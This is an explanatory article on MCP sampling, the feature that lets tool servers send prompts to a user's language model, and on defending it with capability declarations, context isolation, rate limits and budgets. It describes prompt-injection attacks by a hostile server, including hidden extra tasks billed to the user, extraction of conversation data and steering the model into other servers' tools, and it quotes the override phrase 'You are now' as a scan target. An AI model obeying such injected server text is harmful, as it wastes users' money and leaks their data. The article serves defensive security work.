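# Capability declarations, context isolation and rate limits on tool servers' requests to a language model

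## What a tool server can ask of a model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. In most MCP exchanges, the model requests something, such as a file, a database record or a weather report, and a separate program called a server supplies it. A feature called sampling reverses these roles by letting a server send its own prompt to the user's language model and receive the answer. Third parties write many of these servers and the user pays for the model, so it matters how much a server can request. Capability declarations, context isolation and rate limits are three ways to restrict these requests.

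### Host, client, server and model

The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor or a chat program. It has access to a language model, which usually runs on the computers of a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A server (or tool server) offers tools, data or prompt templates to the host. The client is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server and can refuse that server's requests.

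The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation illustrates the arrangement with Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The editor creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server that handles local files. Sentry's server runs on Sentry's platform. The file server runs on the user's machine, where it can read anything the operating system allows without using the protocol. Restrictions in the client apply only to what passes over the connection.

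Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not read all of it or "see into" other servers.

### Tool calls and sampling requests

In an ordinary tool call, the model sends a request and the server responds. The host first merges the tool lists of all its connected servers into one registry, which it gives to the model. Each entry has a name, a description and an input schema. When the model's output contains a call to one of these tools, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model initiates the calls, and it recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

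In sampling, the server sends a request and the model responds, which reverses their usual roles. The name comes from machine learning, where sampling from a model means generating text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and providers bill by the token.

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of a server that offers a tool named `summarize_file`. Without sampling, the server reads the file and summarises it with its own algorithm. With sampling, the work goes as follows.

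1. The user, in a code editor, asks for a summary of a file.
2. The host passes this to the model along with the registry of tools, and the model's output is a call to `summarize_file`.
3. The client sends the call to the server, which reads the file.
4. The server sends the client a sampling request. It contains the text of the file and an instruction such as "please summarize this document in three key points".
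5. The client shows the request to the user, who can approve it, edit it or refuse it.
6. The client forwards the approved request to the host, which runs the model on it.
7. The client shows the model's answer to the user, who can again approve or change it, and then sends it to the server.
8. The server returns the summary as the result of the original tool call.
9. The host adds that result to the conversation, and the model writes the reply that the user reads.

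The model runs three times here (steps 2, 6 and 9), compared with twice without sampling. The server supplies the prompt for the second run. The host treats that run as a separate model call, so it doesn't include the conversation in the editor unless the client adds it. The order of messages has changed since 2024. In the July 2026 revision, the server includes the sampling request in its reply to the tool call, and the client repeats the call with the model's answer attached.

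The human review in steps 5 and 7 is recommended but not required. In MCP, as in most internet standards, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) uses SHOULD to recommend "a human in the loop with the ability to deny sampling requests", and Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) keeps the same wording. A client that shows the user neither the request nor the answer departs from the recommendation but breaks no requirement to show them.

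### What the request contains

The server fills in every field of a sampling request. The client, which sits between the server and the model, has more control over some fields than others.

| Field | What the server writes | What the client or user may do |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | The prompt itself: text, images or, in later versions, audio | The user should be able to view and edit it before it goes to the model |
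| `systemPrompt` | Optional standing instructions on how the model should behave | Change it or drop it, without telling the server |
| `modelPreferences` | Optional names of suitable models, and weights from 0 to 1 for cost, speed and intelligence | Ignore them; the client makes the final choice of model |
| `maxTokens` | The largest number of tokens that the answer may have | Stop earlier, but not go beyond it |

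The documentation's standard example contains a single message asking for the capital of France, a system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant, a hint that Claude 3 Sonnet is preferred and a limit of 100 tokens. The client's reply contains the answer, the name of the model that produced it and the reason generation stopped. Optional fields let a server request context from connected servers or, in later versions, give the model tools to use while it answers.

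Every entry in `messages` has a role, which must be either "user" or "assistant". There is no role for text written by a program the user installed, so the summarising server labels its instruction as coming from the user. The user's actual words appear in the request only if the server copies them in or the client adds them.

The Model Context Protocol schema describes `maxTokens` as a way to prevent "runaway completions", and it does that for an honest server. But the server chooses the limit, which covers only one answer, so an attacker who controls the server can set it high and send the request again as soon as the answer arrives. The field therefore restrains the server very little unless the client applies a lower limit of its own, which the schema permits.

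### Why the feature exists

A program that calls a language model directly needs an API key, which the provider uses to identify and bill the customer. A server that uses sampling does not need one, because the host already has access to a model. The author of a small summarising tool therefore does not have to open an account with a provider, build the provider's software library into the tool or pay for the tokens that strangers use.

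Model Context Protocol's *client concepts*, a guide to what clients offer servers, gives a more demanding example. A travel server queries the airlines and finds 47 flights to Barcelona. Choosing one means weighing a cheap overnight flight against a convenient morning one, and a language model can make that judgment more easily than a fixed rule can. So the server sends the list with the user's preference for a morning departure and at most one layover, and allows 1,500 tokens for the answer. It gives intelligence a weight of 0.9 and cost only 0.3. The user pays for the request, so the server's author has no strong reason to economise.

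The client keeps the choice of model, partly out of necessity. A server cannot know which models a given user has, so its hints are only fragments of names. "Sonnet" matches any model with that word in its name, and a client with access to Google's models alone may substitute a Gemini model of similar ability. The arrangement has a benefit for privacy too. The contents of the user's file can go to a provider that the user or the user's employer has already accepted, where a server with its own key would send them to a provider of its author's choosing. (The maintainers of MCP nonetheless deprecated sampling in July 2026, and now advise new servers to call providers directly.)

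### What a hostile server could gain

Unit 42 assumes that the host, the client and the model all work correctly and that only the server is untrustworthy. The server may have been malicious when the user installed it, or an attacker may have taken it over later, for instance by tampering with an update. Unit 42 built working attacks of this kind against a coding assistant. An attacker who controls the server would want four things.

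An attacker's most obvious target is the user's paid tokens. A server can add a second task to its request for a summary, and the model will do both on the user's account. An attacker may also want private data. If the client attaches part of the conversation to the server's prompt, the prompt can include an instruction to repeat it, and the model's answer goes back to the server. A third target is influence over the conversation. Whatever the server returns in step 8 becomes part of the text that the model reads in step 9 and in later turns, so a sentence that looks like an instruction may change how the model answers from then on. Finally, an attacker may want to act through other tools. Because the host merges the tools of all servers into one registry, text from the summarising server can lead the model to call another server's tool, such as one that writes files.

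An attacker can attempt the last three without sampling, by planting text in an ordinary tool result. Sampling adds a second channel, in which the server writes the prompt. It also lets the attacker use a paid model for any work they choose, which tool results do not directly allow. A client that refused every sampling request would close this second channel but would still be exposed to attacks through tool results.

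These attacks use prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from its user. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which sentences have the user's authority. Sampling adds a difficulty because the server is allowed to write instructions. The request to summarise a file is legitimate, but the request to write a short story afterwards, which the user pays for, arrives in the same message with the same role.

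Security engineers sort the resulting harms into two older categories, confidentiality and integrity. A server violates confidentiality when it reads what it should not, which includes leaks of private data. It violates integrity when it alters or steers what it should not, which includes influencing the conversation and acting through other tools. Stolen tokens fit neither category well. The harm is their cost, which a client can meter more easily than influence.

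### Controls that do not depend on the model

One defence against prompt injection is to train the model to refuse injected instructions, or to warn it about them in the system prompt. Another is to search the text for signs of an attack. Unit 42 recommends scanning sampling requests for hidden characters and phrases such as "You are now", and scanning the answers for instructions about future requests. Both approaches are useful, but they depend on judging wording, so an attack can still succeed if the scanner misses its wording and the model obeys it.

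A structural control limits what the software permits, regardless of the model's output. If the client never adds the conversation to a server's prompt, the server cannot extract it from the model in that call, however it words the prompt. Such controls follow the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The summarising server needs one text answer, a few hundred tokens long, about a file it has already read. It does not need the user's earlier messages, a tool that writes files or fifty model calls in a minute.

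MCP has a feature called roots, with which a client tells a server which folders to work in. *Client concepts* states that a server SHOULD respect these folders, but that servers "run code the client cannot control". Because roots rely on the server's cooperation, they prevent accidents by well-behaved servers but do not stop a malicious one. Stopping a malicious server requires file permissions or a sandbox, which the operating system enforces. Likewise, any restriction on sampling holds against a hostile server only if the client or the operating system enforces it.

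The Model Context Protocol specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and leaves it to the developers of hosts and clients to implement them. For example, it has recommended (SHOULD) rate limiting of sampling since the first version, but has not required it.

Unit 42 lists three controls as structural protection against abuse of sampling. A capability declaration states which features the client supports, and so determines which requests a server may send. Context isolation keeps a server from reading the user's conversation or other servers' data. A rate limit caps the number of requests a server can make in a given period, and a budget does the same for tokens or money.

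## November 2024: capability declarations in the first specification

The first MCP specification, dated 5 November 2024, required only one of the three controls, the capability declaration. A client that supported sampling had to declare this when opening a connection. The specification recommended, but did not require, that servers use only the capabilities the client had declared.

### The opening handshake

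MCP programs exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for calling functions in another program. A request carries an identifying number and the name of a method, and the response repeats the number. A notification has no number because it needs no response. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2024) requires every connection to begin with three messages.

1. The client sends an `initialize` request with the protocol version it wants to use, its capabilities, and its own name and version.
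2. The server responds with a protocol version that it supports, its own capabilities, and its name and version. If the client cannot use that protocol version, it SHOULD disconnect.
3. The client sends a notification that it is ready.

Until that notification arrives, the server SHOULD NOT send any requests except pings, which test the connection, and log messages. A minimal `initialize` request from a code editor might look like this:

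```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 0,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2024-11-05",
    "capabilities": { "sampling": {} },
    "clientInfo": { "name": "ExampleEditor", "version": "3.2" }
  }
}
```

A client declares that it supports sampling with the entry `"sampling": {}` and omits the entry if it does not. The braces are empty because sampling had no settings in 2024, although the format allowed them. The entry for roots, for example, could contain `listChanged`, which means that the client will notify the server when its list of folders changes. A year later, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a setting for sampling requests that give the model tools.

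The client makes its declaration in the first message, before the server has sent even its name. The host may know which server it is connecting to, because the user configured the connection, but the protocol provides no information to help it decide what to declare. The server's reply comes after the declaration and lists what the server offers (tools, prompts, resources, logging), but the specification defined no standard entry for a server that uses sampling. A user who installs the file-summarising server therefore cannot learn from the handshake that it will send prompts to the model, and the first sign is its first request, if the client shows it.

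### Declaring a feature and granting a permission

In MCP's handshake, the server doesn't ask for permission to use sampling or state a purpose, and the client doesn't issue a signed permission that the server could present later. On a phone, by contrast, an app asks for access to the camera, the user agrees or refuses, and the operating system enforces the decision.

Adobe's *Client capabilities* (2026), written for developers who use its ColdFusion web platform, explains that enabling a capability signals that the client "is prepared to handle specific types of requests". Adobe's *Declaring capabilities* distinguishes capabilities from permissions with the example of a server that declares that it offers tools and includes one that deletes users, while authorization rules restrict who may call that tool.

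The 2024 specification supplied no such second set of rules for sampling. Model Context Protocol (2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol but said that clients and servers MAY negotiate their own arrangements. Without such an arrangement, the name in the server's reply is only self-reported.

An MCP capability is an entry in a list of features. The term is a little confusing because in operating-system security, a "capability" is a token that programs cannot forge and that gives its holder a specific right, such as reading one file. In January 2026, researchers proposed signed capability certificates for MCP, which would bring the protocol closer to the older meaning.

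Compatibility seems to have been the main purpose of the handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* says that negotiation gives both sides "a clear understanding of supported functionality" and keeps the protocol extensible. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) credits the Language Server Protocol, a standard that lets code editors work with analysis tools for many programming languages. Programs that use that standard also exchange lists of features, so that an editor doesn't call a function that a tool lacks. Such a list can also help against a hostile program, but only if the receiving program refuses anything not on it.

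### What happens to an undeclared request

If the editor doesn't declare `sampling` and the summarising server sends a sampling request anyway, the server goes against a recommendation in the 2024 specification. The lifecycle page states that both parties SHOULD "only use capabilities that were successfully negotiated". MCP uses the definition of SHOULD in BCP 14, the internet-standards document that defines such words. It allows exceptions when the developer has good reasons and has weighed the consequences.

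The architecture page has stricter wording, "Both parties must respect declared capabilities throughout the session", but this is not a formal requirement, because the specification gives "must" its formal meaning only when it appears in capitals.

Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) kept the SHOULD in the revision of 26 March 2025, and the revision of 18 June changed it to MUST. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists this as one of nine major changes, in a single line that gives no reason. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) for the revision of 25 November kept the MUST. For the protocol's first seven months, a server could therefore send sampling requests to a client that had not declared the capability without breaking a formal requirement.

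The 2024 Model Context Protocol specification didn't tell clients how to answer such a request either. Its sampling page gives one example of an error, with the code -1 and the message "User rejected sampling request", which applies when a person has seen the request and refused it. A client could return -32601, the general JSON-RPC code for a method that the receiver does not provide. In practice, the answer depended on the software library the developer had used to build the client.

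At first, for example, the client in the official Python library never declared sampling. *Add client sampling*, a January 2025 code change on GitHub, let developers supply a handler, a function that receives the server's request and returns an answer from a model. From then on, the library declared sampling if the developer had supplied a handler and omitted it otherwise.

That change did not deal fully with undeclared requests. The new code replied to a sampling request only if a handler existed, and had no branch that returned an error if one did not. A server that asked anyway could be left waiting. (The 2024 specification recommended timeouts on all requests to prevent hung connections.)

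A later version of the library does return an error. One of its tests, in a copy published by Morph, connects a client without a handler to a server whose tool uses sampling. The client calls the tool, the tool requests sampling, and the client refuses with the message "Sampling not supported", without running a model on the server's prompt. The tool then fails, and the client receives that message as the result of its original call, so the user who wanted a summary gets an error instead.

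An honest server can avoid this by reading the declaration first. A developer reported on GitHub that a sample server written with the official C# library threw an exception when he called its sampling tool from Visual Studio Code. Someone replied that the server can check whether the client has declared sampling. If the client has not, the summarising server could use its own algorithm instead, though the summary would probably be worse.

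The libraries can also make this check automatically. Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)* documents an option, `enforceStrictCapabilities`, that blocks outgoing requests for anything the other side has not declared. It is off by default because a strict check would break connections to earlier versions of the library, which did not declare capabilities correctly. The documentation says the default will change. Even then, the check would only catch mistakes, because it runs inside the program that sends the request, and an attacker who writes the server can switch it off or use no library at all.

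The July 2026 revision was the first to include a dedicated error for missing capabilities, which the server returns to the client rather than the reverse. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, that revision removes the handshake and has the client declare its capabilities with every request. The Model Context Protocol library documentation says the new code, -32021, means that processing a request needs a capability the client did not declare in it. A server can therefore report the problem without first sending a sampling request that the client will refuse.

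### What the declaration protects

A client with no sampling handler has no code to pass a server's prompt to the model, so the server's requests never reach the model, whatever they contain and however often the server sends them. This protection does not depend on recognising an attack or on the server following the specification.

This protection comes from the missing handler, and the missing declaration only signals it. If a client had a working handler but left `sampling` out of its list, a sampling request might still reach the model, depending on how the developer had written the client. Libraries reduce this risk by linking the declaration to the handler. In the client library for Google's Dart programming language (Dart, 2025), adding sampling support also sets the declaration. mcp-use, a third-party library, declares sampling when the developer sets a handler, if the protocol version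 in use supports it. With libraries like these, a client cannot do sampling unless the developer adds support for it, which is a sensible default.

For a client that does support sampling, the declaration gives almost no protection, because it only turns sampling on or off. The same entry covers the travel server's request to choose among 47 flights and a hostile server's request for a short story that nobody asked for. It covers one answer of 100 tokens and a thousand answers at the model's maximum length. The client can't use it to limit the summarising server to the one short answer it needs for each summary. The client also can't narrow the declaration halfway through a session. If it begins to distrust a server, it has to refuse the requests one by one or disconnect.

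The host creates a separate client for each server, so it can declare sampling to a company's own server and omit it for one that the user downloaded yesterday. The protocol permits this but doesn't require it, and provides no information to help the host choose. mcp-use lets a developer set a global handler for all servers and separate handlers for individual servers, which override the global one. If the developer sets only the global handler, every server gets the same access to the model.

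The client sends its name and version along with its capabilities, so a hostile server knows from the first message which program it is dealing with and whether sampling is available. The server could then send hidden tasks only to clients that are not known to show every prompt to the user.

### Requirements and recommendations in 2024

The first specification required all programs to support the message format and the lifecycle. Everything else was optional, including sampling. For a client and server that did use sampling, these were the main safeguards:

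| Safeguard | Who should apply it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sampling in the handshake | Client | MUST |
| Handle sensitive data appropriately | Both | MUST |
| Use only negotiated capabilities | Both | SHOULD |
| Wait for the client's ready notification before requesting sampling | Server | SHOULD |
| Give a person the chance to deny each request | Client | SHOULD |
| Let the user view and edit the prompt | Client | SHOULD |
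| Show the user the answer before the server gets it | Client | SHOULD |
| Check the content of messages | Both | SHOULD |
| Limit the rate of requests | Client | SHOULD |
| Set timeouts on requests | Both | SHOULD |
| Obtain explicit approval for any sampling request | User and host | "must", in lower case |
| Obtain consent before exposing user data to servers | Host | "must", in lower case |

The sampling page has only two requirements in capitals. The second is hard to test because the page does not explain what "appropriately" means, so a developer who sends a user's file to a model provider without asking could claim to have met it. The declaration is therefore the only safeguard whose absence an outside tester could reliably detect.

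The two lower-case rows come from the specification's overview page, which states that "users must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests". The sampling page only recommends this, with a SHOULD, which may explain why readers understood the rule differently. A guide by Stainless, a company that makes tools for software developers, states that "all sampling operations require human approval", while the comments in the Dart library say the client "should" request approval. The Dart comments are correct. Someone who writes a server based on the Stainless guide may assume that a person sees every prompt, when the client is allowed to send prompts straight to the model.

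### The case for leaving enforcement to clients

The first design principle on the architecture page is that servers should be "extremely easy to build". Hosts therefore take on the complicated work, including enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. For sampling, the host has to do this, because a hostile server would skip its own checks.

There is also a reasonable argument for flexibility, because hosts differ. The sampling page does not prescribe how to present a request to the user. A chat program can open a dialog box, but a program that processes documents overnight has nobody to ask, and it could not use sampling at all if human approval were strictly required. With a recommendation, its developer can substitute another control, such as a short list of approved servers.

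The objection is that developers can ignore recommendations. A client that shows the user nothing, sets no limit on requests and checks no content still meets the 2024 rules on approval, rate limits and validation, because all are SHOULDs. It also makes the same declaration as a client that does all three, so the handshake does not reveal the difference. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, made a similar but broader complaint about the protocol fourteen months later. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) refers to "ambiguities inherent in MCP implementations" and sets out to identify where the protocol itself may need to change.

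A MUST would not have guaranteed compliance, but it would probably have changed what some client developers built. In the attacks that Unit 42 describes, a malicious server attacks through an honest client, and the developers of honest clients read the specification and mostly try to follow it. For sampling, the June 2025 change put a stricter rule mainly on the wrong party. It requires the server to stay within the client's declaration, a requirement that an attacker will ignore. The rule on human approval, which applies to clients, remained a SHOULD.

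The designers' argument therefore justifies putting the checks in the client, but not making all of them optional. The overnight program is a good reason not to require human approval in every case, but a client can count requests whether or not anyone is watching. The specification could have required a rate limit instead of recommending one, and let each client choose the number.

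## 2025: rate limits, budgets and approval in client programs

The Model Context Protocol specification recommended limiting the rate of sampling requests but gave no number, unit or period, and the revisions of June and November 2025 added none. Developers who wanted to follow the advice had to decide what to count, over what period and for which servers, and what the client should do when a server reached the limit.

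### Limiting the number of requests

The simplest design counts the requests in each clock minute and rejects any after the tenth. But a server can still send ten requests in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next, so twenty arrive within two seconds.

A token bucket, a standard rule for limiting network traffic, avoids this. It works with permits. (Engineers traditionally call the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens that a language model reads and writes.)

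1. The client gives the server a bucket that holds at most b permits, and fills it.
2. The client adds permits at a steady rate r, and discards any that do not fit.
3. Each request uses up one permit. If the bucket is empty, the client refuses the request or makes it wait.

In any period of length t, the bucket starts with at most b permits and gains at most rt, so at most b + rt requests can pass. With b = 5 and r = 10 a minute, the limit is 15 requests in any one minute and 605 in any hour. The burst size b lets an honest server send a few requests in quick succession, while r limits the long-run average rate.

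The client also has to assign each bucket to the right server. Servers report their own names, so a client that counted by name would give a full bucket to any server that changed its name. Counting by the entry in the host's configuration is safer, as is keeping the count when a server disconnects and returns. A second bucket shared by all servers would limit an attacker who has published several of them. *MCP Sampling*, an online tutorial for developers, suggests that loops one user runs on the same server should share a budget.

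Refusing a request is also awkward, because the November 2025 specification lists error codes for a user's rejection and for badly formed tool results, but none for a server that has reached a limit. A non-malicious server therefore has no standard way to distinguish "try again in twenty seconds" from "no", and may give up or retry at once. The client can instead hold the request until the limit allows it, but this keeps the user's original tool call open, and that call may time out.

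### What to count

A limit on requests does little to limit cost, because requests vary so much in size. Suppose a client allows ten requests a minute, and the provider charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A server that uses the full limit makes 600 requests an hour. If each answer is 4,000 tokens long, the output comes to 2.4 million tokens an hour and costs $48. If each prompt is also 100,000 tokens long, the input comes to 60 million tokens and costs another $240. The total is $288 an hour, or about $2,300 over an eight-hour night. Under the same limit, 600 questions as short as the one about the capital of France, with answers of 100 tokens, would cost a little over $1.20 an hour.

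Some models cost more. Gulf News' *New Claude Opus 5 promises near-flagship performance at half the price* gives prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens for a model that Anthropic released in July 2026. At those prices, the heavy traffic would cost $360 an hour.

In both cases, input makes up five sixths of the bill, so a client that lowers `maxTokens` to a sensible figure still leaves most of the cost uncontrolled. A client can cap five quantities, but no single cap covers everything.

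| Cap on | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Rapid repetition | A few very large requests |
| Input tokens | Long prompts and long attached context | Short prompts that ask for long answers |
| Output tokens | Long answers | Long prompts with short answers |
| Money | High total spending | Cheap attacks, such as one request for private data |
| Rounds of a tool loop | Loops that do not finish | A loop that the server restarts as a new one |

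Users understand a budget in money best, but the client needs an up-to-date price list for every model to track spending. A money budget also fits poorly with subscriptions, where a user pays a monthly fee and may never see a price per token. If a server uses too much, these users are more likely to exhaust their allowance than to get a large bill, so a cap on tokens makes more sense. The client should then count tokens from expensive models more heavily.

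A request's use of a token or money budget isn't known until the answer is complete. If a server has 10,000 output tokens left and sends fifty requests at once, each for up to 4,000 tokens, a client that deducts tokens only after each answer may allow all fifty, for a total of up to 200,000 tokens. To prevent this, the client can reserve each request's maximum before it runs the model and return the unused part afterwards. It would then admit two of the fifty requests and refuse the rest.

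### How loops grow

Input grows fastest when a server uses the model in a loop. A debugging tool, for example, might run a test, send the error message to the model, apply the suggested fix and run the test again. Each sampling request is a separate model call, so the server has to resend any earlier exchanges the model should take into account. Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision, which let servers offer the model tools during sampling, gives an example that starts with a question about the weather in Paris and London. The second request contains the original question, the model's two tool calls and both results.

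Suppose that the first request contains n tokens and that each round adds m, including the model's answer and the new result. The total input over k rounds is then

n + (n + m) + (n + 2m) + … + (n + (k − 1)m) = kn + mk(k − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. With n = 5,000, m = 2,000 and the same input price of $4 per million, the totals are as follows.

| Rounds | Input tokens in the last round | Total input tokens | Cost of input |
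|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.56 |
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 | $1.92 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 1,760,000 | $7.04 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10,400,000 | $41.60 |

Twenty unrelated requests of 5,000 tokens each would use 100,000 input tokens, so the repetition makes the loop's input almost five times as large. Many providers charge less for input that repeats an earlier prompt, which would reduce these costs but not the token counts.

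The formula assumes that every round adds the same amount, but a hostile server can add more. If it inserts a 50,000-token result after the first of twenty rounds, each of the other nineteen rounds repeats it. That adds 950,000 tokens and roughly triples the total without increasing the number of requests.

The November revision recommends (SHOULD) that both parties limit the number of rounds. An honest server can do this by setting a field on the last round that forbids further tool use, so the model has to give a final answer with what it has.

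Counting rounds is harder for the client, because it receives each round as a separate request with no round number, and the server writes the history in that request. A client could count the earlier tool calls in the history, but a hostile server could shorten the history or start a new one. I would trust a token budget for the whole tool call more than a count of rounds, because the client can measure tokens itself.

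The protocol also has no field where a client can state its limits, so a non-malicious server cannot plan its work to fit them.

### What clients enforced

Visual Studio Code added sampling as an experimental feature on 12 June 2025. According to VS Code's *May 2025 (version 1.101)* (2025), the editor asks for the user's confirmation the first time a server makes a sampling request. The user can also choose which models that server may use and open a log of its requests.

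Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025), in *The Complete MCP Experience*, told users that servers could use their existing model subscription "while you maintain control over security, privacy, and costs". Users had only partial control over costs. Restricting a server to a cheap model lowers the price per token, and the log can reveal overspending afterward, but the release notes mention no cap on the number or size of requests. Once the user had confirmed the first request, the controls they describe would not have stopped the $288-an-hour server, although the subscription's own limits might have.

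VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* describes different controls in the editor's later design, in which shared software runs sessions of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Copilot asks for approval once per server and accepts sampling requests only during an active turn, while it is working for the user. In Autopilot, a mode that cancels servers' requests for user input, the user must have approved the server beforehand. The choice of models and the request log belong to an older component, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, and they don't affect sampling through the shared software.

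Restricting requests to active turns is a useful limit, even without a number. Under the token-bucket rule, the number of requests depends on the time t, and a server that can use the model only during a turn cannot keep running up costs while the user sleeps. The restriction gives less protection during a long unattended task, when a turn may last for hours.

Numerical limits are harder to find, and the clearest examples apply only loosely to sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, includes VT Code, a terminal coding agent with partial support for sampling. Its users can set timeouts, retries and the number of concurrent operations for each provider, but the entry does not specify whether these settings cover sampling requests. Archestra, a company platform, has usage limits and tracks each team's costs, but its entry does not list sampling. The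 *MCP Sampling* tutorial has the most direct example, a limit of five sampling calls per tool to catch runaway loops, but this is teaching code and does not show what finished products do.

Glama's *MCP Sampling Guide* describes a tool that runs code and lets that code send requests to a language model. A developer can enable sampling for a single execution, so the permission ends with the task. The tool logs each call's round number, model, token use and duration, which is most of the information needed to enforce a budget. It stores prompts and answers only as hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. This protects private data, but someone reading the log later could see that a call used unusually many tokens and still not know what the server had asked for.

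Most clients avoided these problems by not supporting sampling. The May 2026 copy of *Example Clients* lists 113 clients, 17 of which support sampling, two of them only partially. The 17 include VS Code, the coding agents goose and Amp, and Postman, a program for testing software interfaces. Claude Code, the Claude desktop program, ChatGPT, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor are listed without it. In *MCP Sampling Support*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complained that sampling was "for some reason" still missing.

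The list omits Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development program, although Microsoft (2025) announced sampling support for it in September of that year. Anthropic's own clients are among those without sampling, even though Anthropic introduced the protocol. The maintainers later gave low adoption as a reason for deprecating the feature. Users of these clients did not need a rate limit on sampling, because servers could not use sampling through them.

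### Approval and approval fatigue

A person can catch problems that a counter misses, such as a request to summarise a file that also asks for a short story. The Model Context Protocol's guide to client features suggests that clients show the exact prompt, the choice of model and the token limit. It also allows users to approve trusted operations automatically. The guide claims that the human-in-the-loop design "ensures" that sampling cannot compromise security without the user's explicit consent, but that can be true only if the client shows the requests and the user reads them.

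Users cannot realistically read every request from a busy server carefully. If the user reviews both the prompt and the answer, ten requests a minute require twenty reviews, or one every three seconds. The weather example needs four approvals for a single question about two cities, and a twenty-round debugging loop would need forty. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 words, reading the new text at an ordinary speed would take about six minutes per round and about two hours for the whole loop.

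Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who see many approval prompts to accept them without reading. VS Code asks about sampling once per server instead of once per request. According to its guide to managing servers, it also automatically approves ordinary tool calls to a local server if the user runs that server in a sandbox, which restricts the server's access to files and the network. These design choices are indirect evidence that VS Code's developers took approval fatigue seriously, or at least found constant prompts impractical. They do not show how often users approve a harmful request, and a firm estimate would need an experiment that hides hostile requests among harmless ones.

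A sandbox can reasonably replace approval prompts when the danger is a damaged file, but it does not help much with sampling. The sandbox has to leave the MCP connection open, so the server can still send the client prompts for the model, which runs outside the sandbox at the user's expense.

When a client asks only once, the user gives permission after seeing at most one prompt, and a hostile server can make that prompt harmless. An attacker could also take over an honest server after the user has approved it. VS Code asks the user to confirm trust again when a server's configuration changes, but a server's code can change while its configuration stays the same.

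Approval is also a poor way to control spending. Each request from the $288-an-hour server costs 48 cents, which few users would refuse. The harm comes from repeating the request 600 times an hour, and a client can count requests far more reliably than a person can. In its 2026 paper, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) puts missing rate limits in a different threat category from faulty input checks and from confusing instructions with data. That separation seems right, because a user who reads every prompt carefully may still fail to notice the total cost.

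### What a limit costs honest servers

Any cap low enough to stop abuse quickly will also stop some legitimate work. For example, a tool might summarise a 150,000-token technical manual by dividing it into 30 pieces of 5,000 tokens, requesting a 500-token summary of each, and then sending a last request that combines the summaries into a 1,000-token answer. This takes 31 requests, 165,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens, and costs 98 cents at the earlier prices.

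A token bucket with b = 5 and r = 10 a minute would delay this tool by a little over two and a half minutes but let it finish. The tutorial's limit of five calls per tool would stop it after a sixth of the manual. If the tool handled the refusal badly, the user might mistake a summary of the opening chapters for a summary of the whole manual.

A budget of $2 for each tool call works better here. The manual costs less than half of that, while the $288-an-hour server would reach the limit in 25 seconds. But $2 is too low for the debugging tool. If the model writes 500 tokens in each round, nineteen rounds cost $1.94 and the twentieth would bring the total to $2.12. The client would stop the loop just before the end, leaving the repair unfinished after the user had paid almost the full price.

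A fixed cap for all servers is easy to build and needs no attention from the user, but the developer has to choose it without knowing the task. A cap high enough for debugging also lets a tool that should need only one short answer waste the same amount.

Separate budgets for each tool follow the principle of least privilege more closely. The file-summarising tool might get 5 cents and the debugging tool $5. It is hard to decide who should set these amounts, because a hostile server would ask for too much and most users don't know what a debugging loop should cost. The 2025 request format also has no field that identifies which tool call a sampling request belongs to, so a client with several calls open at once may be unable to determine which budget to charge. A budget for each call also needs a limit for the whole session, because text in a tool's result can lead the model to call the same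 tool again and start a new budget.

When a budget runs out, the client can instead ask the user whether to extend it. After $2 of spending, it might report that the debugging tool has made nineteen requests and ask whether to allow another $2. This replaces forty prompts about text with a single question about money, which the user is much better placed to answer. The figures should come from the client's own count, since a hostile server would give false reasons to continue. The client should also limit the number of extensions, or the user will start approving them out of habit.

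For a program with a user present, the best of these options is probably a modest budget per tool call, combined with a token bucket to limit bursts and a fixed ceiling for the session. The program would ask the user before exceeding the per-call budget. A program that works overnight has to stop at the ceiling and save its partial results, so its owner should set the budget for each job in advance.

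Even a well-chosen budget limits only how much a server can spend. At these prices, a single short request that extracts a password from an attached conversation would cost about a cent, so it could easily fit within the budget.

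## November 2025: tools admitted to sampling, conversation context withdrawn

A server can extract a password in this way only if the client has attached the conversation to the server's prompt. The server can request this with the `includeContext` field of the sampling request. In the revision of 25 November 2025, the maintainers of MCP advised servers to stop using that field to request context. The same revision let servers give the model tools to use while it answers.

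### What includeContext asks for

The Model Context Protocol (2025) schema defines the field as a request to attach context "from one or more MCP servers (including the caller)" to the prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Enum ContextInclusion*, a reference page for the official C# library, defines each of the field's three possible values in one line.

| Value | What the server asks the client to add |
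|---|---|
| `none` (the default) | Nothing |
| `thisServer` | Context from the server that sent the request |
| `allServers` | Context from all servers that the client is connected to |

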